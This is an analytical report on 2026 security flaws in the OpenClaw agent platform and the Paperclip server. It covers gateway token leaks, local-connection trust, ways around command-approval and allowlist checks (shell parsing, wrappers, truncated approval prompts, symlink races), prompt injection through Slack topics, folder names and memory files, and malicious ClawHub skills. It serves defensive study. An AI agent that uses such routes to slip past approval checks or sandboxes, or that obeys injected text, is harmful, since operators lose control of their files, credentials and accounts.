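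Even when the software knows who is speaking, it can be wrong about what that person may do. Some operators let anyone on Slack send the agent direct messages. GitLab describes a flaw in which OpenClaw treated this setting as permission for those people to use privileged commands, bypassing the usual restrictions. A related flaw appeared as late as July. Telegram sends a program an event called a callback when somebody presses a button in a chat, and OpenClaw could mark that person as authorised before it checked the list of people allowed to give commands (GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026)). In both cases the remedy is to check permission to give commands separately from permission to send messages, and to do so before acting.

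### Messages without a checked signature

An adapter that checks the right field can still be deceived if the whole message is forged. Many services deliver events through a webhook, an address on the operator's side where the service sends a web request for each event. Anyone else who can reach the address can also send requests to it. Services therefore sign their requests cryptographically, and the receiving program should refuse any request whose signature is missing or wrong.

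OpenClaw's optional voice-call plugin, which lets the agent use the telephone, failed to do this in two ways. The plugin needed a public key to check signatures on requests from the telephone service Telnyx. If the operator had not configured one, the plugin skipped the check and accepted every request, as OSV's *CVE-2026-26319* (2026) records. Security engineers call this failing open; the plugin should have refused the requests. An outsider could therefore send fake telephone events that OpenClaw would treat as real.

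The flaw mattered only where an operator had installed and enabled the plugin and outsiders could reach its webhook, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-26319*. Version 2026.2.14 fixed it. The developers moved the check into a central function and strengthened its tests, according to GCVE's *GHSA-4hg8-92x6-h2f3* (2026). An explicit setting still lets developers accept unsigned requests on a test machine.

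The other failure involved Twilio, a competing telephone service, and ngrok, which gives a program on a private machine a temporary public address through a tunnel. An optional setting made the free version of ngrok work with the plugin by skipping the signature check. The plugin then mistakenly treated any request arriving through the operator's tunnel as coming from Twilio, although anyone who found the public address could use that tunnel. GCVE's *GHSA-C37P-4QQG-3P76* (2026) confirms that an operator had to turn on both the plugin and the setting, so the default installation was safe.

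The setting existed because Twilio's signature depends on the public address to which it sent the request. A program behind a tunnel sees a local address instead, so a genuine signature appears to be wrong. Since version 2026.2.14, the setting has only let the plugin work out the original public address and check the signature against it, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22435 · Npm · Openclaw* describes. This restored the check and kept the compatibility operators wanted. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw's documentation had called the old behaviour "less secure", which made it sound like a matter of preference. The maintainers repaired the setting and published an advisory, though they could perhaps have dismissed the report as a risky choice by the operator.

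### CVE-2026-25253: a token sent to a stranger's server

The gateway's token gives an operator's full access, so a flaw that leaks it is serious. In January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found such a flaw.

The flaw was in the Control UI, the web page through which an operator manages the gateway. A link to this page could include the address of the gateway to connect to. As soon as the page loaded, it connected to that address without checking it and sent the stored token. If the operator opened a link written by an attacker, the token could go to the attacker's server. The attacker could then use it to change the agent's configuration and run commands on the operator's machine. The developers had assumed that only the operator would choose the address in the link.

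Gateways that listened only on their own machine were also vulnerable. That setting blocks connections from other computers, but here the operator's own browser made the outbound connection. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and says it could affect anyone who had signed in to the Control UI.

Since version 2026.1.29, the page has asked the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This is an improvement, but it relies on the user noticing that an address is wrong. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a stricter fix for a similar mistake in the tools that the model calls. A tool call could name any gateway address, and OpenClaw would send its token there. OpenClaw now connects only to the machine's own addresses and the remote gateway that the operator has configured, even if an attacker persuades a person or a model to approve another address.

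The new version could not protect tokens that had already leaked, so the University of Toronto, in its *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* of 4 February 2026, told users to update and to replace their tokens if they had visited untrusted sites with an older version. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. Later that month, SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* reported that attackers were still exploiting flaws in older versions, but did not say whether this flaw was among them.

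### ClawJacked: trust in local connections

In February, Oasis Security reported a different gateway flaw, which it named ClawJacked (The Hacker News, 2026). The gateway wrongly treated any connection from the same machine as coming from the machine's owner. This flaw, CVE-2026-32025, does not involve a leaked token.

Treating local connections more leniently is reasonable because the desktop app and the command-line program connect from the operator's machine, and constant prompts would make them tiresome to use. But a web browser also runs on that machine, and it runs code from every site its user visits. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that browsers let a page open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection, to a program on the visitor's own computer. The gateway treated such a connection as local even when a stranger had written the page.

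OpenClaw had relaxed three protections that would have helped. It did not always check which website a browser connection came from, it set no limit on wrong passwords from the local machine, and it approved new local devices without asking. A malicious page that guessed the password could therefore gain an operator's rights. Version 2026.2.25 checks the origin of browser connections in more cases and limits their failed password attempts, even when they are local. It also no longer silently approves a device when the request comes from a web page outside OpenClaw's own interface. Local programs can still connect almost as easily as before because the new rules target browsers.

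Oasis Security and OpenClaw's maintainers agree on how the flaw worked but describe its seriousness differently. Oasis wrote that any website could take over an agent "with no plugins, extensions, or user interaction required". The maintainers called the problem "serious, but conditional" in their advisory, which appears in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026). For the attack to work, the gateway had to use a password that an attacker could guess, and the user had to open a malicious page.

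Two of these conditions are easy to meet. People often open unfamiliar web pages, and in Oasis's tests a page could try hundreds of passwords a second, fast enough to find most passwords that people invent. The type of credential matters more, because guessing posed no practical danger to a gateway that used a long random token. Neither Oasis nor the maintainers estimated how many installations used a password instead. Oasis sells software for controlling what agents can access, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but it also praised the maintainers for shipping a fix within 24 hours.

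### Messages from another agent

The remaining OpenClaw case, GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645, involves messages between sessions rather than a connection from outside. OpenClaw lets an agent in one session send a message to another session, for example to delegate part of a task. Model suppliers generally expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so the receiving session stored these messages under the role "user". OpenClaw kept no record of where they had come from.

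Other parts of the program, and the model itself, treated everything under that role as coming from a person. A session under someone else's influence could therefore pass on instructions that looked like the user's own, and OpenClaw's memory functions could save them as the user's statements. The maintainers compared this to a "confused deputy", the traditional name for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it (CIRCL's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026)).

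Changing the role would have caused trouble with the suppliers, so in version 2026.2.13 the developers kept it and added a separate record of each message's origin: an external user, another session or OpenClaw itself. The memory functions check this record and no longer treat another agent's message as the user's. When OpenClaw rebuilds a conversation for the model, it also puts a short note before such messages saying they came from another session.

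The record is the stronger half of this fix because ordinary code reads it and follows it every time. The model only gets a note, which it may ignore or misunderstand like any other text. The same limit applies to the impersonation in *Agents of Chaos*, where an agent accepted a stranger who had taken its owner's display name. Developers could delete the name comparison from the Nextcloud Talk adapter, but they have no equivalent way to remove a model's tendency to trust a familiar name. When the speaker's identity matters, the software has to establish it before involving the model.

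### The same assumptions in Paperclip

Paperclip, the server that assigns work to several agents, has a much smaller public record of flaws, but it contains similar mistakes. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), published in August 2026, describes three flaws that Oasis Security found. Field Effect, another security company, dates the fixes to 16 April, and the catalogue entry for the most serious flaw followed a week later. The flaws show that Paperclip's developers made the same assumptions as OpenClaw's, though three flaws from one company's assessment cannot show whether Paperclip is safer.

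The closest parallel is with ClawJacked. In its local development mode, Paperclip treated every request from the same machine as coming from an administrator. A malicious web page could exploit this through DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a program on the visitor's machine as part of the attacker's website. The page could then have Paperclip run commands on the developer's computer. The attacker did not have to guess a password because this mode required none, which helps explain the score of 9.6. The fix makes Paperclip reject requests with unexpected host names. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, places this fix in version 0.3.1, while Layani and Field Effect name only 2026.416.0. Versions from 2026.416.0 onward should include it by either account.

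The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-41679, received the maximum score of 10. It affected Paperclip servers that required users to sign in. Anyone could open an account without confirming an email address, then approve their own request for a powerful access key. Paperclip organises agents into "companies", which only an administrator of the whole server could create directly. However, anyone with the key could create a company by importing it from a file. Because the file can define an agent that runs commands, a stranger could run commands on the server. From version 2026.416.0, importing a new company requires the same administrator rights as creating one directly.

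This resembles OpenClaw's Slack flaw, in which permission to send messages also let people give commands. In both programs, the developers protected the obvious route to a powerful action but overlooked another. This mistake is easy to make in agent software because many ordinary features can lead to a command being run. In Paperclip, for example, importing a file can determine what the server runs.

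The third flaw, with a score of 8.3, was simpler. Several of Paperclip's web addresses answered requests without checking who sent them, and they disclosed information about agents' tasks, their skills and the state of the server. Version 2026.416.0 added the missing checks. Layani blames the design as well as the individual oversights, because it relied on developers remembering to add an access check to each part of the program. If a server refuses every request that no rule explicitly permits, a forgotten rule breaks a feature instead of silently leaking information, and somebody will soon report the broken feature.

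## Checks that approve one action while the software performs another

Even when OpenClaw knows who sent a request, it must still decide whether the agent may carry out a particular action. To decide, it checks a description of the action, such as a command's text, a file path or a web address. A large class of flaws arises when the software then does something the description did not capture.

Suppose an operator lets the agent run one script, which sorts the Downloads folder. The shell may interpret the command differently from the check, so that the command also affects other files. Somebody may rewrite the script after the check but before the script runs. Or the check may examine only an outer layer, such as the program that starts the script, and miss what runs inside it.

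### Commands that the shell interprets differently

Before a shell runs a line, it replaces variable names with their values, turns wildcards into lists of matching files, and runs any command nested inside another. In allowlist mode, OpenClaw has to predict from the command's text what the shell will do.

OpenClaw made an early mistake with simple text tools, such as programs that count words or show the first lines of a text. It let them run without approval because they were supposed to process only the text passed to them, not open files. OpenClaw checked their arguments for file names but then passed the command to a shell, which could turn a harmless-looking argument into a file name. The tools could then read any local file, though only in certain configurations, according to GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026).

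OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced* describes the current rule, which forces these arguments to remain literal text, so the tool receives the same words that OpenClaw checked. But the rule has to apply everywhere the agent can run commands. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) recorded the same kind of mistake in commands on paired devices.

Suwansathit and colleagues examined three other allowlist flaws, which the developers patched between 22 and 24 February. In one, OpenClaw's parser (the code that breaks a command into its parts) and the shell handled a line break inside quoted text differently, so the parser could miss a nested command that the shell then ran. GCVE's *GHSA-9868-VXMX-W862* (2026) lists 2026.2.22 as the fixed version. OpenClaw now refuses any command that contains this kind of line break.

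Another of the three flaws involved abbreviated options. OpenClaw blocked certain options of otherwise harmless tools but checked only for their full names, and many Unix tools also accept shortened ones. OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8.8. OpenClaw now expands each abbreviation before checking it and rejects unknown or ambiguous options.

The line-break fix is safer than the abbreviation fix because OpenClaw no longer has to interpret the difficult text, though the fix also blocks some harmless commands. The abbreviation fix copies a rule from the tools, so it works only while OpenClaw's copy matches the tool on the operator's machine.

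In April, the data security company Cyera found another difference in how OpenClaw's check and the shell handle commands. A command can include a block of text, and the shell may replace variable names in that block with their values. The check did not account for this, so an allowed command could reveal passwords or keys stored in environment variables. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* gives the flaw, CVE-2026-44115, a score of 8.8.

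According to *OpenClaw's exec allowlist analysis rejects shell expansion in unquoted heredocs*, a project advisory republished by the security company Corgea, version 2026.4.22 refuses blocks in which the shell would replace anything but still accepts blocks marked as literal text. This closes the gap in the check, but any program that OpenClaw starts with those variables can still read them.

### Checks that stop at an outer layer

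Wrappers are programs that start other programs, for instance with a time limit or a lower priority. If an allowlist names only the wrapper, it permits any program the wrapper starts. OpenClaw recognised several common wrappers and, when an operator chose "always allow", saved the permission for the program the wrapper would start.

The third flaw that Suwansathit and colleagues examined was that OpenClaw's approval check did not recognise BusyBox or Toybox, each of which packs many Unix tools, including a shell, into a single program. An operator who permanently approved one command run through BusyBox's shell had in effect approved every later command run that way. OpenClaw now identifies which of the bundled tools is being run, and does not save the approval if it cannot do so safely. The developers had to write a new module for this, which the researchers take as evidence that the original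 design assumed a fixed set of wrappers.

A check can also examine the command inside a wrapper program but ignore the wrapper. GitLab's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026) describes approval prompts that showed only the inner command, although a different outer program would run. In another case, OpenClaw removed spaces from the text it displayed but not from the command it executed, so the approver could see one program's name while another ran (GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq*, 2026). According to its current documentation, OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact program, arguments, working directory and environment.

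OpenClaw shortened very long commands in the approval window but kept the full text for execution, a flaw tracked as GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9. An approver could read a harmless beginning, click "allow" and unknowingly permit whatever followed. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.0 and lists 2026.5.18 as the fixed version.

This flaw did not give strangers access to the agent. Exploiting it required a long command, either from someone who already had access or from a model manipulated by text in its input, and a person had to approve that command. GitLab classifies the flaw as an access control error, while VulnCheck's *Command Truncation in Exec Approval Display* classifies it as a misleading user interface. Both descriptions fit, because the window showed the approver only part of the command and OpenClaw then treated the approval as permission to run all of it.

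Corgea's *OpenClaw* includes the maintainers' advice for older versions to avoid approving unusually long commands. This is sensible for newer versions too. An approval window that shows the command accurately gives the approver a chance to notice a harmful instruction, but few people will read several screens of shell code before they click.

OpenClaw originally did not check container settings at all. It passed them to Docker unchanged, on the assumption that they came from the operator. A malicious plugin, or an agent able to edit the configuration, could therefore weaken the sandbox while OpenClaw still reported the command as sandboxed. The worst setting gave the container access to the connection that programs use to control Docker, so a program inside could start another container with access to the host's files.

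The fix for this flaw, GHSA-w235-x559-36mg, added 691 lines of code and removed six. OpenClaw now refuses to let a container mount certain system folders, Docker's control connection, or any parent folder that would expose them. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from the size of the change that the sandbox had previously depended entirely on Docker's defaults.

The new check is a denylist, so it protects only the places its developers thought of, and it can't protect private folders that an operator has deliberately mounted.

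### Targets that change after the check

Sometimes a check's result is correct when the check runs but out of date by the time the software acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. It is a type of race condition, in which an attacker tries to change something between the check and the action.

In the simplest case, someone could obtain approval for a command that ran a script, then rewrite the script before OpenClaw ran the command. Comparing the approved command with the executed one could not detect this, because the command had not changed.

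The maintainers needed several attempts to fix it. On 7 March, they changed OpenClaw to record the contents of an approved script and refuse to run it if the contents had changed. This covered scripts in shell and a few other languages. The next day, they found that the check missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. They made a second change on 9 March. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) calls this change a complete fix and lists 2026.3.8 as the first safe version.

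OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* describes other ways of running scripts that still escaped the check because the developers were working from a fixed list. Since version 2026.3.11, when a command that needs approval starts an interpreter, OpenClaw instead refuses the command unless it can identify exactly one script file to record.

This gives a fairly strong guarantee about that file, but none about other files the script loads later. The project's documentation calls the protection "intentionally best-effort".

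File paths have a similar problem because symbolic links look like ordinary files or folders but lead somewhere else. Suwansathit and colleagues counted eight path advisories in the February snapshot. In these cases, OpenClaw could check that a path appeared to stay inside a permitted folder before working out where any links led. Resolving the links first fixes the basic mistake, but somebody may still replace a file or folder with a link after the check.

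CVE-2026-44112, the most serious of the four flaws that Cyera reported on 22 April, affected OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use. OpenClaw checked that a file's path was inside the permitted folder, then wrote to that path in a separate step. An attacker who inserted a link after the check but before the write could redirect the write to another part of the host, for example to change a configuration file or plant a program that would run later. CVE-2026-44113 was the same mistake in reading files, and it could expose passwords and other private data.

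The project published advisories and fixes for all four flaws the day after Cyera's report. According to Corgea, when OpenClaw reads a file, it now opens the file first and then checks the open file's location. Changing the path afterwards has no effect because OpenClaw reads from the file already open. On operating systems that cannot report an open file's location, OpenClaw checks each parent folder instead, which probably gives a weaker guarantee.

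For writes, it resolves the final location, refuses unsafe links, and uses functions that confine the write to the permitted folder, as Corgea also records. Both fixes are in version 2026.4.22. They protect the folder's boundary, but a manipulated agent can still damage files inside it.

The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-44118, was an identity mistake like those in the gateway and the channel adapters. A local program with a valid token could claim to be acting for the owner, and OpenClaw accepted the claim. OpenClaw now uses tokens issued by its own server to determine whether a program is acting for the owner. Cyera warns that an attacker who could already run code in the sandbox could combine this flaw with the two file flaws to steal data, take control of the agent and keep that control.

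The combination is plausible, but Cyera's evidence about how many people were at risk is weak. It cites two internet search services, which found more than 65,000 and more than 180,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw installations. Neither figure shows how many used OpenShell or ran a vulnerable version. An attacker also needed a way into the sandbox first.

MITRE's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* (2026) gives CVE-2026-44112 a severity score of 9.6, while Corgea's copy of the advisory gives it 5.3. The MITRE record also includes a 7 May assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which lists no known exploitation. The flaw mattered most to operators who had turned on a sandbox, since without one there was no sandbox boundary to cross.

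OpenClaw had fixed a very similar race three weeks before Cyera's report. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes how, before version 2026.3.31, the code that read files in remote sandboxes checked a path and opened it in separate steps. The fix did not cover OpenShell's code, which is one reason the project has since gathered its safer file functions into a shared library called fs-safe.

Web addresses can change in the same way. Agents routinely fetch web pages, but some addresses lead to private machines or to a cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs running on the provider's computers. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a program to contact such an address.

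The February snapshot includes seven advisories about ways around OpenClaw's address check. In these cases, a forbidden address written in a different notation could pass the check. Developers can fix this by converting every address to one standard form before checking it.

Domain names are harder to check because their owners decide which numerical address each name leads to. In a blog post about its security plans, OpenClaw explains that its software looked up a name once to check it and again to fetch the page. If the address changed between the two lookups, the software could approve a public website and then connect to a private machine.

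A reliable check has to examine the address that the software actually connects to. OpenClaw can use a component called Proxyline to send its traffic through a proxy, which makes the connection itself and can refuse forbidden destinations. This removes the gap between the check and the connection for that traffic. Some traffic can bypass the proxy, including connections made by other programs that the agent starts. A permitted website may also still contain malicious instructions.

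### Can a text filter be made complete?

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the three command flaws they examined share the false assumption that OpenClaw can determine what a command will do from its text. What a command does also depends on how the shell divides the text into words, which program finally starts, and which options that program accepts. Each flaw involved one of these factors. Unix users can combine programs in almost unlimited ways, so the researchers do not think a longer list of forbidden patterns would solve the problem.

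A filter cannot permit all harmless commands and refuse all harmful ones, because many useful commands start an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python, and no method can predict what every possible piece of code will do. Three flaws alone would not prove this.

A check can still be safe if it is allowed to refuse some harmless commands too. If OpenClaw permitted a single program with fixed arguments and started it directly, there would be no shell to reinterpret the text. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest something close to this for commands on the allowlist. This approach would remove the mistakes in reading shell syntax, but the permitted program could still do harm, and many ordinary tasks would have to run another way.

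The OpenClaw project accepts much of this criticism, writing in its blog post that "String matching is not enough". Its parser now checks every program it finds inside common shell wrappers. In PowerShell, a shell widely used on Windows, OpenClaw refuses forms that it cannot interpret. It also refuses to run some scripts under an approval "instead of claiming semantic coverage it does not have", and its documentation recommends a sandbox or a separate machine for such work.

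In some places, the developers have gone further and made OpenClaw execute the same version of a command that it analysed. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) describes a wrapper that OpenClaw's policy interpreted differently from the operating system. Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw has built the command it runs from its own analysis. If the analysis is wrong, the command may fail or do something unexpected, but it should no longer start a program that the policy never examined.

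In July, GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) reported that OpenClaw could approve one version of a wrapped command but build a different one to run.

Refusing whatever the parser cannot interpret works only if the parser detects the failure. OpenClaw version 2026.5.12 fixed two flaws in which it did not. In one, OpenClaw could interpret a combination of shell options differently at approval and at execution (Corgea's *OpenClaw*). In the other, some commands went through a branch of the parser that skipped the allowlist decision (GitLab's *CVE-2026-53866*, 2026).

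In June, NixOS's *Authorization Bypass via flock wrapper* reported another wrapper, flock, which runs a program while holding a lock on a file. Until version 2026.6.9, commands run through flock could bypass the limits on saved approvals. A parser that does not recognize a wrapper treats it like any other program, so nothing triggers a refusal.

These later flaws show that the parser is complicated code with its own vulnerabilities, and that attackers can look for any remaining difference between how the parser and the shell interpret a command. They do not show that using a parser was a mistake, because a simple text comparison would probably have missed the same cases and many easier ones.

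The maintainers' severity ratings suggest that they expect only modest protection from the filter. In OSV's *GHSA-48wf-g7cp-gr3m*, they rate one wrapper flaw "medium" because it bypassed a safety control rather than authentication. That is reasonable when the main danger is an accidental command, but less reassuring when a web page has manipulated the model, because the filter may then be the only protection for the operator's files. A sandbox suits that case better because it can limit which files a command reaches without having to interpret the command.

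## Untrusted text and third-party skills

Unlike a word processor, an agent that opens a letter containing the sentence "delete all files" may delete them, because its model can't reliably tell instructions from other text. Text can therefore trigger actions as code does, even when nobody has made a programming error.

Model developers try to separate system instructions, the user's messages and tool results with markers. Models are trained to respect these markers, but nothing guarantees that they will. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which outside text imitates the markers, so that part of a document looks like part of the conversation. Software can remove imitation markers, but it can't remove every sentence that sounds like a request, because people often want an agent to follow a document, such as an installation guide.

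The checks after the model don't solve this, because they examine only the tool call and not the text that prompted it. A tool the operator has blocked stays blocked even if a manipulated model calls it, so Suwansathit and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that such a model may call a tool the policy would have denied, making the policy irrelevant. The policy fails when the attacker needs only permitted tools. For example, an agent that may read files and send messages can leak a private file without violating the policy.

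### Text in passing, in memory and in skills

The danger of a piece of text depends partly on how it reached the model. An injected instruction in an email or web page normally lasts only for the conversation in which the agent read it, though it can still do damage in that time.

OpenClaw builds the system prompt for each new session partly from text files in the agent's workspace, as HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* explains, so anything planted in those files returns every time. Planting text in an agent's long-term memory is called memory poisoning, and Wang and colleagues note that its influence can persist long after the original source has disappeared. Closing the conversation or taking down the web page the text came from doesn't help, and the operator has to find and delete the planted text. That may be difficult, because a saved rule about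 where to send reports can look the same whether the operator dictated it or the agent picked it up from an email.

A malicious skill doesn't need to disguise its instructions as the operator's. The operator installed the skill so that the model would follow it.

### Data fields that became instructions

Injected text can arrive through ordinary data fields as well as through messages and documents. Suwansathit and colleagues identify four advisories in which OpenClaw put text from such fields into the model's context. The fields were Slack channel details, log headers, linked resource names and folder paths.

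OpenClaw could copy a Slack channel's topic or description into the system prompt, according to *CVE-2026-24764* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Anyone able to edit the topic could therefore write text that the model might treat as a standing instruction. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

OpenClaw also put the path of its working folder into the system prompt unchanged. A folder's name could contain line breaks or invisible characters that made the rest of the name look like a separate instruction. OpenClaw has removed such characters since version 2026.2.15, according to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026). This stops a folder's name from breaking the prompt's structure, but the model still reads the ordinary words in the name.

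These two flaws work in much the same way, but the folder flaw scores 8.6 and the Slack flaw only 3.7. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) gives the lower score, although the record's title includes "Remote Code Execution". The ratings use different versions of CVSS and different assumptions about the attacker's starting position and the resulting harm, which is rated as limited for the Slack text and severe for the folder name. In practice, the harm depends largely on which tools the manipulated model can use.

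The resource-name flaw involved links that another program passes to OpenClaw. Cybersecurity Help's *Code Injection in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the software inserted a link's title and address into the prompt without properly checking them. Whoever supplied the link could put instructions in either field.

Log entries are a less direct route. Outsiders could write text into the gateway's logs because the gateway recorded details supplied by callers, such as their browser's name, without cleaning them or limiting their length (GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026)). When the security company Eye Security tested this flaw, OpenClaw detected the injected text in its logs and refused to act on it. That is encouraging, but it was a single demonstration. Eye Security still classified the flaw as an injection risk because the outcome depends on how people use the logs and how well the other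 safeguards work.

Developers can easily overlook such fields because they are only information in a program without a language model. Cleaning them one at a time leaves any field that developers miss unprotected. A more general remedy is to record where each piece of text came from, which OpenClaw began doing in February for messages between sessions. Suwansathit and colleagues write that outsiders can't forge this record with arbitrary values, because the software accepts only three labels. However, a fixed list only blocks invented labels and doesn't ensure that a permitted label is true.

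OpenClaw reserved certain origin fields for one type of client, but it relied on each client's own description of itself to identify that type. A client could therefore claim to be the permitted type and fill in the fields. GitLab's March advisory, *GHSA-6xg4-82hv-cp6f* (2026), explains that the gateway should have relied on verified permissions instead.

On 9 April, GitLab listed two further mistakes that could let text enter the context as a trusted system event. In one, the text was output from background tasks (GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026)). In the other, it came from a webhook that wakes the agent (GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026)). The webhook's sender had authenticated, but this gave it permission only to wake the agent, not to write its system instructions. OpenClaw already distinguished trusted events from untrusted ones, but its code put this text in the wrong group.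 Labeling text by origin therefore helps only if the software assigns the labels correctly, and even then the model may ignore them.

### Why a skill has the operator's trust

According to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent reads a skill's short description when it starts, loads the full instructions when a request matches that description, and runs any scripts as the instructions direct. Skills therefore form a software supply chain, like the packages that programmers download to avoid writing everything themselves. In both cases, people run code from strangers and depend on whoever distributes it.

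Attackers can reuse malicious code from software packages in skills. Guo and colleagues found a calculator skill with the same malicious code as an earlier Python package, except for the address it contacted. But a skill can also do harm through its text alone, which a scanner built for packages may not examine.

OpenClaw did little to distinguish a skill's author from the operator. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, it saved downloaded skills without checking a signature or checksum and passed their instructions to the model unfiltered. A signature would show who published a skill and that nobody had altered it since, though not that the publisher was honest. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, June 2026), OpenClaw's public skill registry, ClawHub, had proposed signing but not yet introduced it.

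Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity. The skill can act through any account the agent is already signed in to, and its activity looks like a normal session to the service. A sandbox can limit which files the skill reaches, but not what the skill does with an account the agent needs for its work.

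Some malicious skills targeted the user directly. One on ClawHub claimed to provide financial data but tricked users into installing malware. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the agent passed on the false installation advice as authoritatively as its other answers. Users who followed it ran the malware themselves, so OpenClaw's checks on the agent's commands did not apply.

### How many malicious skills?

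The best-known count of malicious skills comes from *ClawHavoc* (2026), a post by the security company Koi, which audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 to be malicious. The post is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, but Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov checked each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to what appeared to be a single campaign, which disguised them as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders, updaters and other useful programs. Koi's breakdown by theme adds up to 345, so it probably counted a few skills twice.

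IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, dates Koi's first count to 1 February. By 16 February, Koi's total had risen to 824 and the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from about 12 to less than 8 per cent. IMDA describes these skills as "currently flagged", but fewer were probably still available, since Koi had already sent ClawHub its first list for removal.

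Other early counts vary widely. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed were malicious. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2 per cent, and a report by the Chinese security company Antiy of 1,184 malicious uploads. These companies examined different sets of skills, and an upload count can include skills that ClawHub has since removed.

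By 31 May, ClawHub's own system had rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3 per cent. The registry was probably cleaner by then, but the comparison with Koi's 12 per cent exaggerates the improvement because the later figure covers only skills that were still public and relies on an automated reviewer's ratings. Koc and colleagues, who published the ratings, say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are.

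None of these figures measures the number of attackers. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that two accounts had published 81 per cent of them. One uploader can add hundreds of near-copies to a registry, so deleting them all may remove only one threat. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reported that known malicious skills were still on ClawHub, along with a newer kind that does harm through its normal functions.

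### ClawHub's checks and ratings

ClawHub began by scanning skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about seventy antivirus programs, and automatically banned people who published known malware. This doesn't catch a skill that claims to summarise logs but also sends them to a stranger. In June, OpenClaw announced a broader system that it had built with the chip company NVIDIA. Each new version now goes through three scanners before publication:

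- VirusTotal looks for known malware and addresses with a bad reputation.
- Static analysis searches the code and text for dangerous patterns without running anything.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to find hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between what a skill claims and what it does.

An AI reviewer called ClawScan weighs the results together with the skill's origin and moderation history, then rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings can't block a skill on their own. ClawScan also produces a Skill Card, which lists the skill's publisher, capabilities, origin and review findings. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information instead of copying the publisher's description. That should make the card more reliable, but users still have to read it and decide whether the skill needs so much access.

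OpenClaw describes additional ratings for plugins, including held, quarantined and revoked. Each rating applies to a single release, because an update can make a harmless package malicious. ClawHub can block downloads of releases it has quarantined or rated malicious, but it can't block downloads of packages from elsewhere.

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the three scanners on all 67,453 skills. The table shows the share of skills in each category that each scanner flagged:

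| ClawScan's rating | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The scanners rarely agreed. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three, and 82 per cent of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. Koc and colleagues argue that this reflects the scanners' different purposes, since VirusTotal checks files for malware and SkillSpector checks instructions and permissions. That explains much of the pattern, but the table doesn't show which scanner was right. ClawScan receives the scanners' results before it rates a skill, so VirusTotal's close match with the malicious rating may partly reflect how much weight ClawScan gives it.

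The ratings also cover more than malware. ClawScan rated an OpenClaw maintainer's television remote control suspicious because its description did not make clear that it could also take commands through Telegram. It rated a browser skill malicious for promoting ways around websites' bot checks, though it did not necessarily harm the person installing it. A registry can reasonably refuse such a skill, but users learn little about the reason from the label "malicious".

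False alarms take up much of the moderators' time. In a post with figures up to the end of April, OpenClaw reported closing more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly marked suspicious. Authors of harmless skills have more reason to appeal, so these figures don't show how often warnings are wrong overall. Each skill under appeal carried a warning until moderators resolved the case.

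Those appeals came before the June system. By 31 May, more than a third of all skills were rated suspicious. OpenClaw intends this rating to mean "review before trusting", but few users will carefully review every third skill they want. The project recognises this danger, writing that a system which "screams about everything teaches users to ignore it."

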